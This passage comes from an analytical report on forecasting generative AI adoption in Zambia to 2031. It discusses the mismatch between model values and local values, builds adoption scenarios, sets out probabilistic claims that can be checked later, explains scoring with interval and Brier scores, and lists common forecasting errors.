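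But the improvement may be shallow. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians called it unacceptable and 42% acceptable. When told to answer as a Russian, the model stereotyped Russians, giving "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%. Even after Khan and colleagues used software to find the best instructions they could, the models' answers differed from people's almost twice as much as the answers of people in different countries differed from one another. These results conflict with Tao's partly because Tao's map reduces ten answers to two averages, in which errors on single questions can cancel out.

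Prompting a model in the local language only sometimes brings its values closer to those of local users. When Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the model's opinions stayed closest to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, however, found that using the local language usually helped. Language seems to affect style more reliably. In drafts that Sakai and colleagues prepared with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three models wrote more indirectly in Japanese than in English. Many of the early African and Asian users that Daepp and Slaughter studied wrote to chatbots in English, so prompting in the local language would not help them.

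Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. It can bring a model's values closer to a country's, according to research that Tao and colleagues review, but few organisations have the resources. The national efforts Tao and colleagues cite are from Sweden and Japan. A single service needs much less. If a Zambian farm line wanted 5,000 example answers and each took an extension officer ten minutes to write, the writing would take 833 hours, or about five months of one person's work. The service would also have to pay to train an open-weight model on the answers. The World Bank argues that countries must adapt imported AI tools to local institutions and data as well as languages. The officers who write the examples also decide the values, so they should come from more than one province.

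Some developers train models to follow a written list of principles, which the public can help write. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose principles and vote on them, then trained a model on the result. It showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own list. The experiment shows that the method works, but not what values it would produce in Lusaka, because no low-income country took part. Written principles can also have too little effect. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested already had some that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but its answers still resembled American ones. Zambia has little influence over a foreign developer's list, but a ministry can ask a panel of users to help write the instructions for its own service.

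For professional advice, giving the model local facts probably works better than giving it a nationality. A clinic's instructions to the model can list the drugs in stock, the national malaria guideline and the distance to the nearest hospital. The Kano result shows that such instructions reduce the problem but don't remove it, so local professionals still have to check the answers.

### Whose values count

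A country's average hides disagreement, and a high similarity score does not mean that most users would agree with the model. Suppose 65% of a country holds one view and 35% the opposite. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions scores 1, the maximum, yet a user picked at random would agree with its answer only 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.55 and agrees with 65% of users. Neither model serves the minority well, and on a disputed question, one that explains both views and who holds them would probably serve more people.

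The case for matching the majority is much weaker when a model makes decisions about people. One survey statement that Durmus and colleagues used was that men make better business executives than women. If most people in a country agreed, a model that matched their opinions perfectly might rank women's loan or job applications lower. This would harm people whose own opinions the average didn't reflect.

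Health advice raises the same problem. Same-sex relations are a crime in Zambia, and most Zambians disapprove of them. An HIV advice line that expressed the majority's view would put off some of the patients most at risk, and a line that recorded their questions could endanger them. A good clinic treats such patients regardless of public opinion, and a model the clinic uses should help them in the same way.

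Critics can fairly reply that a foreign company currently usually decides when to overrule local opinion, which some researchers call digital colonialism. Letting the local majority decide does not solve the problem, because minorities in poor countries have as strong a claim to protection as those in rich ones. A workable compromise is for models to follow local custom on style and etiquette, but to apply published rules against discrimination when they decide who gets something. Local courts, professional bodies and the groups affected should have a say in those rules.

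Professionals disagree among themselves too, which a test with only one kind of reviewer would miss. In Kano, three academic doctors reviewed the plans of 59 patients, chosen mostly because the treating doctors had seen serious errors or large changes in them. The model's comments reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points according to the academics, but by only 4 points according to the treating doctors, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the difference came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics valued the extra care that the model recommended. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, or the treating doctors may have known which patients would keep taking the pills.

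### Putting mismatch into a forecast

A curve fitted to past use already reflects any discouragement caused by a mismatch between a model's opinions or style and those of its users, just as it does for language. This mismatch therefore should not lower a forecast of first use, but it should be included in the forecasts of benefit and harm.

The earlier formula for benefit, A × u × c × q, has a natural place for it. The last factor, q, is the share of people who get good answers and act on them. If q comes from a trial in the country itself, it already reflects any mismatch. If it comes from elsewhere, the forecaster should multiply it by the share of answers that local professionals judge suitable. Harm needs a separate line:

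share misled = A × u × w × a

Here w is the share of users who get advice that doesn't fit local conditions, and a is the share of those users who follow it. In the earlier example for rural Zambia in 2035, 17% of working-age people used AI and half of them asked about farming. Suppose 10% of those asking about farming get unsuitable advice and a third of them follow it, about the rate at which Kano's health workers followed the model. Then 0.3% of working-age people would be misled (0.17 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.33), compared with the 1.5% who would benefit. A ministry should know this ratio, one person misled for every five helped, before it launches the service.

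A ministry can estimate w from the same test questions it uses to compare suppliers. If local experts judge 20 of 200 answers unsuitable, the true share is probably between 6% and 15%.

The Kano figures allow a rough estimate for a clinic tool used in a million consultations. The 2.2 extra unhelpful tests per 100 patients would come to 22,000 tests, or $44,000 at an assumed $2 each. The model's comments also reduced the share of plans that lacked a needed medicine by 2.5 percentage points, which would mean 25,000 fewer patients with such plans. By these estimates the tool is worth having if the health workers' patients resemble Kano's and the clinics have kits to spare. In a clinic that gets 20 kits a week, the extra tests would use up kits that other patients need.

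Changes in writing style need their own forecast because they can happen even when every user is satisfied. If 60% of Zambian office workers draft their emails with AI in 2035 and 85% of the words in those emails come from the draft, models will write about half the text of office email. The 60% is a guess, but with use that heavy, style could change much faster among office workers than in the country as a whole.

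For all of these, a forecaster should assume the mismatch will stay constant unless local tests show a change, since four years of better OpenAI models did not reduce it. The range should be wide in both directions, because a supplier can replace a model overnight and the new one may fit better or worse than the one the ministry tested. The ministry should therefore repeat the 200 questions with every new version.

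## Putting together and scoring a forecast for one country

A forecast for Zambia can combine the growth curve, the costs, the groups reached late and the risks from abroad, but later data must be able to show whether it was right. The main forecast here is for the share of Zambians aged 15 to 64 who will use a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2031, as Microsoft measures it. Microsoft estimated this share at 11.7% in the first half of 2025, 12.3% in the second half and 13.1% in the first quarter of 2026. The forecast runs exactly five years from the last of these estimates, so it compares the same months and avoids seasonal effects.

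### Connection and use

National adoption equals the share of people who are online multiplied by the share of online people who use AI. Misra and colleagues estimated that in mid-2025 about 12% of working-age Zambians used AI, as did 34% of those with internet access. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share who were online, about 35%. The table shows how national adoption changes if one or both shares rise.

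| | Share online | Share of those online who use AI | National adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 35% | 34% | 12% |
| Only access rises | 50% | 34% | 17% |
| Only use rises | 35% | 60% | 21% |
| Both rise | 50% | 60% | 30% |

Raising access alone adds 5 percentage points to adoption and raising use alone adds 9, but raising both adds 18, because the people who gain access also use AI at the higher rate. Forecasting the two shares separately also lets the forecaster see which one was wrong if adoption turns out to be 17% in 2031.

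The starting values need updating to early 2026. In the unrounded estimates, 34.4% of Zambians were online in mid-2025. If that share grew by 1.4 percentage points a year, Africa's average pace since 2015, it reached 35.4% by early 2026. National AI adoption of 13.1% then means that 37% of people online used AI.

That 37% looks too high. The same calculation gives 31% for the Global North. In South Africa, 79.6% of people are online and 23.1% of working-age people use AI, a ratio of 29%, according to Reframed's *South Africa’s AI adoption is outpacing the continent*. Web traffic suggests a much lower figure for poor countries. In May 2025, ChatGPT received nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones, according to *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026).

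The forecast can still use the 37%, because it predicts Microsoft's figure, which is by construction the product of the two shares. A ministry that wants to know the true number of users would need a wider range.

### How fast each share might grow

In the middle case, the share of people online keeps growing at Africa's pace of 1.4 percentage points a year and reaches 42% by early 2031. The low case halves that pace and reaches 39%. Growth has already slowed across the continent, and the memory shortage is making cheap smartphones scarce. Neighbouring Malawi still has a usage gap of about 80%, according to a GSMA estimate reported in Pham's Developing Telecoms article *GSMA*. The price of data can also be a barrier. Mahler and colleagues found that a five-gigabyte package in low-income countries costs more than 15% of the average person's total budget.

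The high case comes from an operator's target. Telecompaper's *Airtel says Zambia needs 10 mln smartphones over 5 years* reports a figure that Airtel gave the country's technology minister. If the working-age population grows from 12 million to 14.2 million, everybody online owns one smartphone, and a phone lasts four years, then about seven million of the 10 million phones would replace old ones and three million would go to new owners. About 7.1 million people would then be online, or 50% of the working-age population. Airtel profits from every new smartphone user and was describing a need rather than making a forecast, so 50% is a sensible high case but would be a poor central one.

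The share of **people online who use AI** rose from 34% to 37% in less than a year, or about 0.15 a year in log-odds. Five more years at that rate would bring it to 55%, which is the middle case. Half that rate would bring it to about 45%. The rate at which handsets spread in Kenya between 2006 and 2009, 0.29 a year, would bring it to about 70%. An app can spread that fast among people who already have phones. According to Reframed, TikTok went from almost nothing to 64.8% of adults in South Africa in roughly three years.

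The low case deserves more weight than the high one, because people new to the internet will probably use AI less. If they used it at half the rate of people already online, the middle case would fall from 55% to about 51%. Mahler and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of people in low-income countries had basic digital skills in 2023, such as sending email or searching the web.

### From scenarios to a range

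The table multiplies the cases and gives each a probability, in brackets. The probabilities are judgements.

| | 45% of those online use AI (30%) | 55% use AI (50%) | 70% use AI (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% online (30%) | 18% | 21% | 27% |
| 42% online (50%) | 19% | 23% | 29% |
| 50% online (20%) | 23% | 28% | 35% |

If the two shares vary independently, the chance of each cell is the product of its row and column probabilities. The middle cell has a 25% chance and the bottom right cell has a 4% chance. The median outcome is 23%.

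A logistic curve fitted to Microsoft's figures for Zambia, with a ceiling of 100%, gives 24%. This is weak confirmation, because both methods start from the same few estimates. Zambia's neighbours are a better check. Their AI use has grown faster than Zambia's, at rates ranging from 0.19 log-odds a year in Botswana to 0.27 in the Democratic Republic of Congo (whose figure is a regional estimate). At those rates, Zambia would reach between 28% and 37%.

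The final forecast is 24%, with an 80% range of 16% to 35%. The range is wider than the table alone would give, because each share could fall outside its three cases and the neighbours' growth could spread to Zambia. Forecasts of Kenyan phone use were off by a factor of two or more over five years.

| AI use in Zambia, first quarter of 2031 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 16% | 10% |
| 16% to 20% | 20% |
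| 20% to 30% | 50% |
| 30% to 35% | 10% |
| Above 35% | 10% |

The forecast can first be checked against the figure for the first quarter of 2027, which should be about 15% on the same path, with an 80% range of 14% to 16%. IT之家 reports that AI use rose in almost every economy in the second quarter of 2026, so Zambia's figure has probably risen a little already.

### Late groups, suppliers and values

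The forecast should give a few group figures alongside the national one. With the odds ratios from Kenyan phones, 24% nationally means about 39% of people in towns and 12% in the countryside, 28% of men and 20% of women, and 6% of the poorest two fifths and 36% of everyone else.

For suppliers, the dependence score assumed a 5% chance each year that one major company leaves, or 23% over five years. Zambia has more control over phone companies. Its regulator cancelled the licence of the mobile operator Beeline for failing to meet several obligations, as Pham reported in *Zambia regulator cancels Beeline licence over regulatory breaches*.

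The working assumption about values was that 10% of a model's answers to local professional questions would be unsuitable, and that better models alone would not change this. The table restates all of this as checkable claims.

| Claim | Probability | What will settle it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20% of working-age Zambians use AI in the first quarter of 2031 | 70% | Microsoft's public dataset |
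| More than 30% do | 20% | The same |
| At least 40% of Zambians are online in 2030 | 65% | The ITU's estimates of internet use |
| Adoption in the countryside is less than half that in towns | 85% | A household survey that asks about AI, such as a future Afrobarometer round |
| ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI is unavailable in Zambia for 30 days or more before April 2031 | 20% | The companies' lists of supported countries, and news reports |
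| Local experts judge at least 10 of 200 answers from the most used model unsuitable | 80% | A ministry's own test in early 2031 |

The fourth and sixth claims can't be settled unless somebody collects the data, so a ministry that cares about them should arrange the survey question and the test now.

The forecaster should also write down in advance which version of a dataset will be used for scoring. Microsoft publishes its estimates as a downloadable file, and Our World in Data republishes them, which provides a second copy. Misra and colleagues suggest adding data from phone apps to future versions, and that could move the figure for a country like Zambia by several points at once. If it does, the fair test is whether adoption in the revised series is 1.8 times as high in early 2031 as in early 2026, which is the central forecast.

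### Scoring the forecast

**Interval coverage** is the share of ranges that contain the outcome. For 80% ranges, it should be about 80%. A forecaster can't check this with one country, so they should make the same kind of range for many. Misra and colleagues had enough data for separate estimates in 17 African countries. If a forecaster made an 80% range for each of them, about 14 should contain the outcome. If only nine did, the ranges were almost certainly too narrow, because well-calibrated ranges would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

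That 1% holds only if errors in different countries are independent, and they are not. Extending the trend between Microsoft's two 2025 estimates to the first quarter of 2026 underestimates AI use in all 17 countries. Either use sped up everywhere at once, or the season affected all the countries. The 17 ranges therefore count as far fewer than 17 separate tests.

Coverage also rewards vague forecasts, since a range from 0% to 100% always contains the outcome. The interval score corrects for this. For an 80% range, it is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If the outcome is 25%, the range from 16% to 35% scores 19. If the outcome is 38%, it scores 19 + 10 × 3 = 49. A range from 5% to 60% would score 55 in both cases.

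**The Brier score** is for claims that turn out true or false. It is the average of the squared differences between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false:

Brier score = average of (probability − result)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that in 2031 Microsoft's figure is 27%, 44% of Zambians were online in 2030, no company has left, rural adoption is a third of urban adoption, and experts reject 14 answers. The six squared differences are 0.09, 0.04, 0.12, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.04, and the forecast's score is their average, 0.06.

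If Microsoft's figure were 18% and only 38% of people were online, the first and third differences would become 0.49 and 0.42, and the score would rise to 0.18, which is still better than forecasting 50% for every claim. But six claims are too few to separate skill from luck, and the first two depend on the same number.

A forecast's score is more informative when compared with that of an alternative. The simplest alternative here is the fitted curve, which gives 24%. If the curve's forecasts are as close to actual adoption as the more elaborate ones over several years and countries, splitting adoption into connection and use added little accuracy, although it would still help to explain errors.

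### Published forecasts

There seem to be few published forecasts of AI adoption in poor countries, and most are too vague to score. Mahler and colleagues expect AI to spread from technology professionals to other sectors, but they give no dates or numbers. Pham reports a GSMA estimate that Malawi's economy might gain $637 million by 2030 if people in the usage gap came online, but the estimate doesn't predict how many will.

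The Brookings commentary's guess of about ten years from invention to widespread use is easier to compare with the forecast here. Ten years from ChatGPT's launch is late 2032. If "widespread" means use by half of all working-age people, the forecast here gives Zambia about a 1% chance of reaching that level by early 2031. The commentary was about the world in general, so both could be right.

### Signs that should change the forecast

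Some events should lead the forecaster to revise the forecast before the next figure arrives. Each size in the table is the difference in 2031 between a Zambia where the event happens and one where it doesn't.

| Sign | Effect on Microsoft's figure | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap phones stay scarce beyond 2028 | About 3 points lower | 37% of people online instead of 42% |
| Voice AI works well in Nyanja and Bemba | About 5 points higher | One year of growth at Thailand's recent speed |
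| Messaging apps build AI in | Little change, or a fall | True use rises, but Microsoft does not see it |
| The leading chatbot leaves | About 3 points lower | It has 60% of users, and a fifth of them stop using AI |
| All American chatbots leave | About 11 points lower | They have 95% of users, and half of them stop |

The estimate for voice comes from Thailand, one of the Asian countries where better local-language models seem to have helped. By Microsoft's figures, the log-odds of AI use there rose by about 0.40 a year between early 2025 and early 2026, compared with 0.15 in Zambia. The same improvement might do less in Zambia, where fewer people have smartphones. It will also be harder to detect there, because the language test that Microsoft cites covers 14 languages, of which only Swahili and Yoruba are native to sub-Saharan Africa. To detect it, somebody in Zambia would have to record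 a few hundred spoken questions and try them on each new model.

If people used AI mainly inside messaging apps, Microsoft's figure would understate adoption, because its method misses questions typed into WhatsApp. Suppose that 42% of Zambians are online in 2031 and four in five of them use an assistant in WhatsApp. True adoption would be at least 34%, but Microsoft's figure might fall because people no longer visit the websites it tracks. The forecaster should then keep the forecast of Microsoft's figure unchanged and start a second forecast based on surveys.

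When a sign appears, the forecast should move by less than the full amount in the table, because it already allows for some chance of that sign. Suppose the forecaster thought good voice AI in Nyanja and Bemba had a 50% chance of arriving in time to add 5 points. The 24% forecast is then an average of 21.5% without it and 26.5% with it. If it arrives in time, the forecast should rise by 2.5 points. If the deadline passes without it, the forecast should fall by 2.5 points, which is easy to forget because no event prompts the revision.

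### Common errors

**Copying one country's curve.** Zambia's forecast for 2031 depends heavily on which curve the forecaster copies. AI use in Kenya has been growing at 0.14 a year in log-odds, which would take Zambia to 23%. The growth rate of AI use in South Africa would take it to 36%, that of handsets in Kenya to 39%, and that of M-Pesa in its first three years to 97%. All four rates were observed in Africa. Using the full range of comparable countries, as the check against Zambia's neighbours did, is much safer than picking the most familiar success.

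Applying the 37% of Zambia's internet users who now use AI to everyone who comes online later assumes that a farmer buying a first smartphone in 2030 will behave like a student in Lusaka today. Mahler and colleagues found that technology workers and teachers account for nearly three quarters of AI use in middle-income countries, and few of the people still offline do either job. South Africa has more than twice Zambia's share of people online, but a smaller share of them, 29%, use AI. If 50% of Zambians were online and 29% of those used AI, national adoption would be 14.5%, barely above today's level.

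**Reporting forecast use as benefit.** A minister may see a forecast that puts AI use at 24% and announce that a quarter of the country will soon "benefit from AI". The World Bank warns in *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* that countries differ sharply in how well they turn access into productivity, jobs and better public services. In 2031, 12% of rural working-age people would use AI, but by the earlier formula for farm advice, only about 1% would gain from such advice.
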